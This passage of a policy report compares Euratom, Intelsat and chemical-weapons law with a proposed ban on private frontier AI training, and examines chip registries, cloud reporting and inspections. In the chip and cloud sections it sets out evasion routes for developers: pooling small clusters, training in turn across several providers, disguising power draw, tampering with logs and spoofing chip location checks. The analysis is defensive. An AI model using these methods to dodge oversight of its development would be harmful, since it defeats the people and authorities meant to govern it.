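These compromises date from the Euratom negotiations. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, the French delegation tried to break a deadlock by accepting that states could buy elsewhere if Euratom's supplies were too small, too expensive or on worse terms than the world market offered. France and Germany kept arguing about ownership until January 1957. In February, the six governments agreed that the Community would own only special fissile materials.

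Article 66 keeps a version of the French exceptions. If the European Commission finds that the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, users may contract directly with foreign suppliers for a year, which the Commission can extend. Members of an AI consortium would probably ask for a similar exception in case its models were late or overpriced. The fuel exception only changes who sells the fuel, but an AI exception would let a dissatisfied member train its own frontier model, which the monopoly is supposed to prevent.

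### Euratom in practice

The Agency opened in June 1960 and hardly ever worked as a central buyer, and its exclusive right has in effect become a veto. Its first rules already let buyers and sellers negotiate directly in times of surplus, and their contract counted as the Agency's own unless it objected. Under the Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021), users choose their suppliers and negotiate freely, but a supply contract is void until the Agency signs it. The Agency normally has ten working days to decide once it has the information it needs. It can refuse with written reasons, or take central control if supplies are in danger.

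The Euratom treaty allowed the member governments to confirm the supply rules after seven years, but they neither confirmed nor replaced them. From 1965, according to a case summary by the legal database InforMEA, France stopped telling the Agency about its transactions. In December 1971 the European Court of Justice ruled in Case 7/71 that the old rules remained in force until the governments adopted new ones. By then France, a founding member, had ignored the monopoly for more than six years. Drafters of an AI treaty should say what happens if a review date passes without agreement, because six years is a very long time in AI development.

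The veto does have force. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) concerned a German nuclear operator, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, that had agreed to buy natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. The Agency was worried about cheap exports from the former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States, so it signed the contract on condition that none of the uranium came from them. The operator challenged this in the European courts and finally lost in 1999. Even so, the industry preferred an occasional veto to a working monopoly. When the operator suggested a formal quota system, the Commission replied in the same decision, which LawPlayer reproduces, that users and producers almost unanimously opposed the idea.

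Another case narrowed the monopoly's scope. The treaty exempts "processing" from the supply rules when the material goes back to its owner or, in some cases, to another destination outside the Community. In 2006 the Court held that processing includes enrichment (Times Higher Education, *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty*, 2006). Agence Europe (2006) reported that foreign producers and enrichment companies in the EU therefore only had to notify the Agency of their contracts, although the Commission wanted all enrichment contracts to go through the Agency. Enrichment, one of the most sensitive steps in making nuclear fuel, can thus fall outside the exclusive right. An AI law that reserved only the supply of frontier models could have the same gap, since a data centre might train a customer's model as a service without supplying one.

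The Agency's right to sign every contract has not freed Europe from suppliers it distrusts, either, because it does not create alternative mines. Russian uranium still made up 15.98% of the EU's natural uranium deliveries in 2025, or 2,346 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

### Intelsat's protected market

Intelsat was protected from competition more for financial reasons than for safety. Its founders wanted a single global satellite system in which busy routes, such as those across the North Atlantic, would help pay for links to poorer countries. It began under interim agreements in 1964 and got its permanent treaty in 1973. Each member government named an investor, usually the national telephone monopoly. The American investor was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created through the Communications Satellite Act of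 1962.

Article XIV(d) of the treaty protected Intelsat from competitors. A member had to consult Intelsat before it, or a company under its jurisdiction, used separate satellites for international public telecommunications. The consultation was meant to ensure technical compatibility and avoid "significant economic harm" to the global system. The treaty did not define significant harm, and Intelsat's assembly could only issue recommendations. Purely domestic satellites needed technical coordination but no economic test, and satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

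National licensing gave Intelsat much stronger protection than this. A rival needed permission from its own government to launch, and from the countries at both ends of a link to connect customers. Many of those governments owned telephone companies that had invested in Intelsat, so they had little reason to admit a competitor. The monopoly would last as long as the main licensing authorities wanted it to.

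The 1962 Act committed the United States to the global system but allowed additional systems if the national interest required them. In 1983 a company called Orion asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, for permission to provide satellite service across the Atlantic, and other applicants followed. On November 28, 1984, President Ronald Reagan determined that separate systems were "required in the national interest".

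Reagan's administration attached two main conditions. The new systems could sell or lease capacity to customers such as broadcasters and large companies, but could not connect to the public telephone network, where Intelsat earned most of its money. At least one foreign authority also had to approve each system and join the United States in consulting Intelsat. The FCC adopted this policy in 1985 and gave several applicants conditional approval. The American government could say it was still honouring the treaty, because it had promised to consult and avoid significant harm, and it believed the conditions achieved this.

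The market then opened in stages. PanAmSat launched the first privately owned international communications satellite in 1988. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable entered service that December and could carry about 40,000 simultaneous calls. Article XIV did not apply to cables. The US government relaxed the telephone restriction during the 1990s. By then competitors were complaining that Intelsat's legal immunities and its owners' control of national markets gave it an unfair advantage.

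In 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, threatening to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised. In July 2001 Intelsat moved its satellites and business into a private company, leaving a small intergovernmental body to supervise commitments to poorer and more remote countries. The company bought PanAmSat five years later. Privatisation came less than seventeen years after the first presidential determination, and the United States brought it about without leaving the treaty.

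### Who gained, and how long the monopolies held

| Case | What the law controlled | Who gained from defection or looser rules | How long exclusivity held |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic energy | Fissile material and the plants that made it | Rival states, then American utilities and reactor makers | 8 years for reactors, 18 for ownership of material, still in force for weapons |
| Euratom | Supply contracts and title to special fissile material | Utilities seeking cheaper fuel, and France | Since 1960 on paper, but users have mostly chosen their own suppliers |
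| Intelsat | International public satellite links | American satellite companies and their large customers | About 20 years |

Governments loosened these monopolies openly, usually when they thought their own industries would gain or foreign rivals were getting ahead. Secret violations by companies did not bring down any of them. This suggests that a member with strong AI companies is at least as serious a threat to an AI consortium as a hidden data centre. Intelsat is the closest case, because the United States did the most to found it and also had the most companies waiting to compete with it. The United States would be in much the same position in an AI consortium.

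The wording of the exclusive right also mattered. A flat criminal ban on private atomic weapons has lasted eighty years, helped by the obvious danger and the lack of lawful customers. Intelsat's members had promised only to consult and to avoid an undefined harm, and Euratom's Agency could approve contracts that others had negotiated. An AI treaty under which members agreed only to consult before a large training run would probably fail once they lost patience with it.

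### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1946 there was hardly any private atomic industry to displace. The government already owned the plants, weapons and material of the wartime Manhattan Project, and the Act told the President to transfer them to the Commission. Frontier AI companies already have models, customers and investors, so a legislature would have to close existing businesses. These companies would fight the law in court and lobby for exemptions from the start, as Orion and PanAmSat did once they had something to sell.

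The atomic monopoly also controlled materials whose relevant properties don't change, so its definitions did not go out of date as a fixed FLOP limit would. Transatlantic cables are a better parallel for more efficient algorithms, because they gave customers a substitute that Intelsat's treaty did not cover.

The biggest difference from nuclear material is that people can copy model weights. Euratom can find missing plutonium by comparing its records with what a plant holds, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The Atomic Energy Commission could recall material from a careless user and know, within the accuracy of its scales, that it had all come back, but a regulator that recovers a stolen model cannot know how many copies remain. Reactors also need new fuel, so a supplier can cut off a user who breaks the rules, whereas a copied model needs no resupply.

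AI chips are like uranium in that few companies can make the best ones, and a developer needs a great many of them in one place or closely linked. A large training cluster resembles an enrichment plant, and the 1946 controls on equipment, transfers and inspection could be adapted to it. A leaked frontier model has no good equivalent in any of the three cases.

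## How states have carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540

A handful of governments could decide whether the atomic and satellite monopolies succeeded. A ban on private frontier training would need working statutes in every country that could host a large data centre, and the law on chemical weapons is the closest thing to a test on that scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed in 2004, requires every country, including those four, to outlaw private acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whatever treaties it has joined.

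### What the Convention asks of national law

The Convention's central ban binds governments. Article VII requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids a state to do, and to make breaches a crime. Each member must apply the same criminal law to its nationals abroad. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. Article VII lets each country set its own penalties. The duty to criminalise conduct abroad covers only "natural persons", so a member can comply without punishing its companies for what they do in other countries.

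Article VI adds a broader duty to ensure that people make and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but a weapon in an artillery shell. Because the criterion doesn't depend on a list, it also covers poisons invented after 1993.

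The Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what companies must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents with very few peaceful uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and Schedule 2 falls between the two.

### Thiodiglycol, from schedule to inspection

Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, is one chemical step away from mustard gas and is listed on Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose an American company makes 12 tonnes of it a year at a single plant. *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, a set of rules from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires the company to file a declaration if the plant made, processed or consumed more than one tonne in any of the previous three calendar years, or if the company expects it to do so in the next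 one.

The company must send its forecast for the coming year by September 3 and its figures for the past year by February 28. If it later decides to start another declarable activity, it must give at least 15 days' notice. The US government then passes the information to the OPCW. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a declaration identifies the building, its production capacity, the quantities involved, the chemical's intended use and the destination countries of any exports.

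At 12 tonnes, the plant is also above the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. OPCW inspectors should make their first visit within a year of the first declaration, and may return up to twice a year depending on the risk. They give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than 96 hours. If an American owner objects, officials need a warrant. The inspectors read production records, look at tanks, pipes and waste, and take samples to check whether the quantities match the declaration, whether any thiodiglycol is missing, and whether the plant has been making any Schedule 1 chemicals.

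A company in a country that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention can export thiodiglycol only to other member countries, apart from weak mixtures, retail goods and a few official transfers. This rule gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

Whether a plant must declare a chemical can depend on how the quantities are counted. The American threshold applies separately to each plant and each activity, so a plant that makes 800 kg of thiodiglycol and consumes another 300 kg has nothing to declare, and neither do two neighbouring plants that make 900 kg each. Thiodiglycol in a mixture counts only if it makes up at least 30% of the mixture. A plant that makes 800 kg of the pure chemical and a mixture containing another 300 kg must therefore declare 1,100 kg if the mixture is 32% thiodiglycol, but nothing if it is 25%.

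Britain also collects figures on quantities below the declaration thresholds. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 253 British organisations reported such quantities in 2025, while nine made full Schedule 2 declarations. The government reports the smaller quantities to the OPCW as national totals.

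### The American and British acts

Britain passed its statute shortly before it ratified the Convention. The United States, though one of the treaty's main sponsors, passed its law only after ratifying. It ratified on April 25, 1997, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2004), and Congress passed the implementing act a year and a half later. The Commerce Department did not publish detailed rules for companies until December 30, 1999, according to the Bureau's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). The Convention gives new members 30 days to make their first declarations, so American industry had no rules for making them until about 31 months after the deadline.

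| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 | Chemical Weapons Act 1996 |
| Main offence | Knowingly making, acquiring, holding, transferring, using or threatening to use a chemical weapon (18 U.S.C. 229) | Making, possessing, transferring or using a chemical weapon, or making military preparations to use one |
| Maximum sentence | Any term of years, or life or death if the crime kills someone | Life |
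| Reach abroad | American nationals, and attacks on Americans | British nationals and British companies |
| Control of Schedule 1 chemicals | Limits on purpose, declarations, advance notice of new plants | Licence to make, hold or use them |
| Time from signing the treaty to passing the act | 5 years 9 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Act and ratification | Act 18 months after | Act about 6 weeks before |

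Both acts copy the general purpose criterion into criminal law, so whether a bottle of chemicals counts as a weapon can depend on the accused's purpose. The American offence was worded broadly enough that prosecutors used it in a case of domestic revenge, but the Supreme Court read it more narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The American act also lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

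The British act has two features that an AI law should probably copy. First, it applies abroad to British companies as well as individuals, which goes beyond what the Convention requires. This matters for AI because a developer that rents chips in another country will usually be a company. Second, the act punishes making a weapon with a life sentence, but handling Schedule 1 chemicals for a lawful purpose without a licence with a fine. An AI law could similarly treat a consortium supplier whose licence has lapsed far more leniently than a company that trains a rival frontier model.

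The British system takes few resources to run. The national authority, a small part of the energy department, deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 eleven organisations received licences for Schedule 1 chemicals, and only two of them could produce these chemicals. The OPCW carried out five inspections, including three at plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on any schedule. One of those three included sampling.

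### How many countries have the laws

The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts a country's legislation as complete if it covers seven "initial measures". These are definitions, control of listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a power to make regulations, and a national authority. On July 31, 2025, 130 of the 193 members had complete legislation, 36 had partial legislation, and 27 had none or had not reported any. In 2013, the figures were 107, 35 and 47.

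After 28 years, a third of the members still lacked a complete law, and 27 had no law at all that the OPCW knew of. Every member except Somalia had a national authority, 192 in total, so at least 26 countries had an authority but no known law for it to administer. Governments find it much easier to name an office than to get a criminal statute through a legislature. Of the 27 countries without a law, 25 had told the OPCW of a draft, but some governments admit that their drafts have been stuck for years.

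The figures are also less reliable than they appear because governments assess themselves. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally kept the previous status of those that did not. Only nine of the 27 countries without a law replied. Some governments reported less legislation than they had in earlier years, partly because their officials had lost track of existing laws.

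Gaps are larger for some specific powers. Only 132 members reported fully applying their criminal law to nationals abroad, and 118 had full legal powers to give inspectors access to facilities. Many of the remaining countries have no plants to inspect, so the gap in access powers matters less than it seems to.

States have been even slower to update their laws. In November 2019, the members agreed to add new nerve agents to Schedule 1, including the Novichok type that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018. The change bound every member from June 2020. Five years later, OPCW figures showed that 82 members had brought it into national law or had not needed to act, and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had done nothing or had not told the OPCW what they had done. A statute that refers to the treaty's schedules can update automatically when they change, while one that reproduces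 them usually needs an amendment. If an AI treaty lowered its computation limit every year and national laws caught up at this pace, most members would enforce limits several revisions out of date.

### Prosecutions

States must also enforce the laws they pass, but there seems to be no official worldwide count of prosecutions under these laws. The British annual report covers declarations, inspections and licences, but has no figures for criminal cases. The OPCW tracks whether governments file their yearly declarations, in papers such as *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Filing is better evidence than a statute that an administration works, but it is weak evidence that anyone looks for companies that fail to declare their activities.

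Most known convictions involve individuals. A federal court in Tennessee sentenced Demetrius Crocker to 30 years in 2006 for trying to get explosives and ingredients for the nerve agent sarin from an undercover agent. A British court sentenced Ian Davison to ten years in 2010 for offences that included making ricin, a Schedule 1 poison. Police work uncovered both men without help from industrial declarations. Declarations cover only companies willing to make them, so governments still need informants and investigators to find people who make or seek these chemicals in secret.

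Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, received one of the few severe sentences given to a commercial supplier. He sold more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol to Iraq in the 1980s, when Saddam Hussein's government was using mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes only in 2005, about twenty years after the early shipments. A company that trained an illegal frontier model could make its money and release the weights long before a similar trial began.

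Commercial cases still seem to be rare. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has found that very few people or companies are held to account for breaking sanctions, including those on chemical weapons. In 2019, however, a court in Antwerp fined three Belgian firms for shipping chemicals to Syria without the required licences. Prosecutions might be rare because companies obey the law, or because nobody investigates them. Obedience is quite plausible for chemical weapons, because an ordinary manufacturer has little to gain from making them. An AI company would have much more to gain from an illegal frontier model, so its government should expect to need more investigators.

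National laws of this kind also do not prevent violations by the government that administers them. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators have found its air force responsible for several later chemical attacks.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network was exposed for selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties dealt mainly with states, and some countries had never joined them. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the resolution requires every state to make it a crime for non-state actors to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport or transfer weapons of mass destruction. It also covers missiles and other means of delivery, and anyone who finances or assists these activities.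 States must secure related materials and control their borders and exports.

A committee of the Security Council's members tracks how states carry out Resolution 1540. Its experts fill in a grid for each country, called a matrix, with separate entries for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. One row might cover whether national law bans private possession, with columns for the statute and the penalty. The experts work from the government's reports and from public sources. An entry shows that they found a relevant law, but not whether the law is adequate or enforced.

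Unlike the OPCW, the 1540 Committee does not classify states as having full, partial or no legislation. Its figures mostly cover what states have submitted. According to the United Nations record of a Council briefing, 185 states had submitted at least one report by August 2025 and eight had not, although the original deadline was in October 2004. Only 48 had submitted voluntary action plans. The United Nations later reported that 156 states had an official contact point for the resolution. A state can use its report to describe gaps in its laws, so submitting one does not show that it has working legislation.

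An older review, the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)*, found that states had adopted more binding measures since 2011 but were still far from full implementation. The committee has limited resources, and the 2025 briefing stressed the need to fill vacancies in its group of experts. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), reported that the United States had to present the committee's yearly report in March 2026 because the Council had not yet appointed that year's committee chairs. The committee had taken part in 26 outreach events since the previous August and published its first guide to national export controls. A full review is due in 2027.

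### Whether the Security Council may legislate

Critics argue that the Security Council acted as a world legislature when it adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, a role the UN Charter does not give it. The Council normally responds to a particular conflict or country, but Resolution 1540 sets general rules for all states, with no end date. The votes of the Council's fifteen members bound all 191 countries then in the UN. India, which was not on the Council, warned that such legislating could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Pakistan doubted that a body with five veto-holding nuclear powers was the right one to oversee non-proliferation, but it voted for the resolution.

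The legal case for Resolution 1540 is fairly strong. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council decides what counts as a threat to the peace and what measures to take in response, and members must carry out its decisions. The threat need not come from a named country. Supporters also argued that a treaty would have taken years and would have missed the states that refused to sign. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective laws" and leaves the wording and penalties to national parliaments. All fifteen Council members voted for it after an open debate in which many other countries spoke, and the Council has renewed the committee's mandate several times since.

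That reply is a weaker answer to the complaint about consent. Parliaments had to legislate on a subject their governments had not negotiated, at the direction of states that had nuclear weapons themselves. Most governments accepted this because hardly any wanted private groups to have such weapons. The Council would have the same legal power over AI, but it could not count on as much agreement.

### Which parts would carry over to AI

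In an AI statute, limits on computation would take the place of the Convention's schedules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty, already sets such limits in tiers. The Convention's rough equivalent of the consortium is the one small facility that each member may keep to make Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as medicine and protective research, under a national ceiling of one tonne. The OPCW inspected Britain's facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory, in 2025. An AI statute could define the consortium's exemption similarly, by naming the site, capping the work and providing for inspections. The large difference is that an AI monopoly would allow only one developer worldwide, while the Convention lets every member have its own facility.

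A register of chips would serve the same purpose for AI as companies' declarations do for chemicals. The MIRI draft would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The thiodiglycol rules set a threshold for each plant, which is tolerable for chemicals but would work badly for chips, because chips in separate buildings can train one model together over a fast enough network. The register should therefore count all chips under common control together. It would also help to collect some figures from smaller owners, as Britain does for chemicals.

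The chemical timetable for reporting past activities is also too slow for AI training. A 100-day training run that began in early January would finish in April, but the report would not be due until the following February. The forecasts and advance notice that the chemical rules also require would be much more useful.

The Convention's treatment of intent is harder to apply to AI, because the Convention makes most chemicals lawful if their purpose is peaceful. Under an AI monopoly, a company that crossed the limit would be breaking the law even if it did so to build a better medical model. Unlike the Convention, the MIRI draft presumes a forbidden aim.

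A test of purpose could be useful below the limit, because a developer might match the consortium's models with much less computation by using a new algorithm or by training on the answers of an existing frontier model. A law could prohibit training intended to produce a frontier model by any method, and use internal targets and investor presentations as evidence of intent. But almost every developer hopes for a better model, so this test, like the capability definitions in the Sanders and Casar bill, would be a better basis for ordering a developer to stop than for imprisoning anyone.

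Some parts of the chemical system have no good equivalent for AI. Laboratories can often find traces of a nerve agent or its by-products after production has stopped, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of the last model it trained. Inspectors would depend on logs and monitoring equipment, which an owner might tamper with. With forty-eight hours' notice, an owner could end a training run and delete the files, but could not hide thousands of chips.

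The Convention also requires less of its members than an AI monopoly would. It bans chemical weapons for everyone, so no company has to give up a product that a competitor may go on selling. Yet 63 members still lack a complete law to implement it. Many of them have little chemical industry, and similar gaps could be tolerable under an AI treaty in countries without large data centres. But such a country could become a haven within months of a developer starting to build one there.

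One answer would be to adapt the Convention's trade rule, which allows exports of Schedule 2 chemicals only to countries that have joined, whether or not they have passed the necessary laws. An AI treaty could allow large chip exports only to countries with an implementing law in force. Governments that wanted data centres would then have a strong reason to pass their draft laws.

### What a Council resolution on AI would add

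A resolution modelled on 1540 could bind countries that had not ratified the AI treaty. It could require them to criminalise private training above the limit, secure frontier model weights, control chip exports and report on their laws. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, these duties would override conflicting obligations in other treaties. Governments outside the treaty would no longer have the legal right to host a company training above the limit.

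Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor leaves a gap that would matter far more for AI. The definition covers only people and entities not acting under the lawful authority of a state. If an AI resolution used it, a government outside the treaty could authorise a local company's training run and so exempt it from the ban. The Security Council could close the gap by prohibiting any training that the consortium had not approved, but that would grant a worldwide monopoly, possibly to a body that several of the Council's permanent members partly owned. India's and Pakistan's objections would have much more force against such a resolution than they had in 2004.

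A resolution would also need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The White House opposed new global governance at the Council's September 2026 meeting, so a resolution is unlikely for now. It could not replace an agreement between the United States and China, but it might help them bring in the remaining countries once they had agreed. Like Resolution 1540, it would carry no automatic penalty for states that ignored it, and the Council would have to vote again to impose sanctions.

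## Registering and inspecting AI chips and data centres

To enforce a limit on training, a national authority needs to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and what those chips are computing. Governments could start finding the chips now, using sales records, electricity data and inspections. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, and some of the best tools for this do not exist yet.

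### Which clusters to register

The MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the most detailed rules. They apply to any set of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, so three standard eight-chip servers in one building would count. Such clusters would be allowed only in facilities that their government had declared to the treaty's technical body and opened to inspectors.

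Governments would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to move the clusters and submit a register listing each cluster's location, chips and network connections, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap. Owners would keep their chips, but an owner with a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it over the network.

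The limit of 16 chips is based on how long they would take to train a model. At their theoretical half-precision speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × (9.89 × 10^14), or about 1.58 × 10^16, operations a second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft starts to require approval, so somebody with 16 unregistered chips could train a small model illegally. Reaching the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP would take two years.

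Ten people with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days if they pooled their chips efficiently, and none of them would have had a cluster to register beforehand. The MIRI draft counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", even in different buildings. The pool would therefore be illegal, but the authority would have no record of its members. MIRI asks governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of smaller numbers of chips. A national law could go further and make sellers report every buyer of a chip as powerful as an H100, while requiring only the larger owners to register.

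| H100s at theoretical speed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | When MIRI expects authorities to have registered all clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | Year 2 |

Judging by MIRI's timetable, the 120-day deadline seems optimistic. Owners might report their clusters by then, but MIRI expects authorities to need about two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

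ControlAI would require a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP per second, which is about 101 H100s at half precision. Licensees would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. The higher threshold suits ControlAI's higher training limit, because a cluster just below it would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. But ten such clusters working together would need less than four months, and ControlAI's brief has no rule for counting them as one. ControlAI also doesn't specify which number format the threshold uses. An H100 is about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so the threshold could be 101 chips or about 50.

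A law with a limit of 10^25 FLOP could sensibly require a licence for clusters of about 100 chips or more and only registration for smaller ones. A university department with three servers would fill in a form instead of applying for a licence.

### Finding the chips

Sales records are the best place to start, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a few firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the servers. These companies' records show who first bought the chips, but can miss resale and smuggling. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s, if brought together, could perform 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry,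 tracking changes of custody, and auditing owners at random.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because an evader could split a training run across several small sites.

Electricity use can reveal large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling. A site that size usually has a substation and a heat signature that satellites can detect. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expects difficulty below 100.

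Utilities already meter the power that data centres use, but meter readings can't be used to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power data would produce false alarms. An owner could also disguise the chips' power use as that of another heavy electricity user, such as an aluminium smelter, so MIRI suggests sending inspectors to every smelter.

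Insiders can report what satellites and meters miss, including a developer's intentions. The MIRI draft would ban retaliation against them, cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting, and offer them asylum. It rates whistleblowing as somewhat useful to domestic authorities for clusters of every size, but not something to rely on. American law already protects some employees who report crimes, though the protection varies by subject and state. A small, loyal team might never produce an informant, and teams may shrink as AI systems do more of the engineering.

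Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to check that nobody moves the chips. But they must first know where the chips are, and they can't determine what the owner has trained by counting them.

Under the MIRI draft, a national authority would have to find most violations itself, because international inspectors would be a weak backup. A country would have to admit them to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed by consensus. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory.

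A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, one that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the chip's secret key could reply from somewhere else. This method would help to expose smuggling, but it would not show whether a chip in the right place is being used to train an illegal model.

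### Finding out what the chips are doing

Hausenloy and colleagues argued in 2023 that a ban would need no extra domestic monitoring because cloud providers "already track the size of training runs". They were partly right. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes the data that providers already keep to bill customers and manage their machines. Ansari lists chip types, hours used, network layout, power draw and data traffic, and considers these records usable today.

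Billing records are better for ruling out violations than for proving them. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 half-precision operations, well below a training limit of 10^25. A customer who rents 10,000 for the same period could just pass the limit at 40% of theoretical speed, but might instead have used the chips to run a finished model for the public. The billing records would be the same in both cases.

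Software can help tell these uses apart, because training has characteristic patterns of power, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that accuracy, most flags would be false alarms if violations were rare. For example, if a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were prohibited training runs, a classifier that erred 5% of the time in each direction would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work on customers who disguise their training.

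The cloud records also leave out companies that own their chips, and no provider can see what a customer does elsewhere. A developer could rent 1,000 H100s from four providers in turn, for 30 days each, and carry the partly trained weights from one to the next. Each provider would see at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations, but the total could reach 1.03 × 10^25. The developer wouldn't need any advanced method of training across sites. Somebody would have to add up the four providers' records to find the total, so the 2023 claim doesn't hold for a developer determined to evade detection.

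A cloud law should therefore require providers to tell a central authority when a customer passes a set fraction of the limit, perhaps a tenth. The authority could add up the totals without seeing anyone's code or data. The same duty should apply to companies that use their own chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests covering in-house computing, and under the proposals in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a large company could not avoid the duty by calling its use internal.

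Totals are only useful if the authority knows who the customers are. Know-your-customer rules, which banks already follow, would make providers verify a customer's identity, real owners and stated purpose. A single provider could do this fairly easily, but front companies, and customers who spread their work over several countries, would be harder to check.

Monitoring built into chips would avoid relying on cloud companies. H100s already have counters that record operations, but Ansari notes that they were designed for debugging and that owners can access them through the chip's firmware. A tamper-resistant meter might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so work that began now would not be useful until about 2032. MIRI hopes technicians could fit equipment to existing chips within one or two years, if the authority already knew where the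 chips were.

A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions mostly involves sending text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not the code. On their own, 128 H100s running at their theoretical maximum speed would take about 91 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and two and a half years to reach 10^25. Groups of this size would exceed MIRI's limit but not ControlAI's.

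### Current powers and bills

Most of the recent American measures concern chips and computing power that go abroad. The government's broadest existing power to demand information from domestic companies is probably section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which covers information needed for national defence. According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Commerce Department used this Act in January 2024 to require reports from AI developers. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, so continuous reporting was unusual and might have faced a legal challenge. In 2019 Congress renewed the Act only until September 2025, so any use of it now depends on a later extension.

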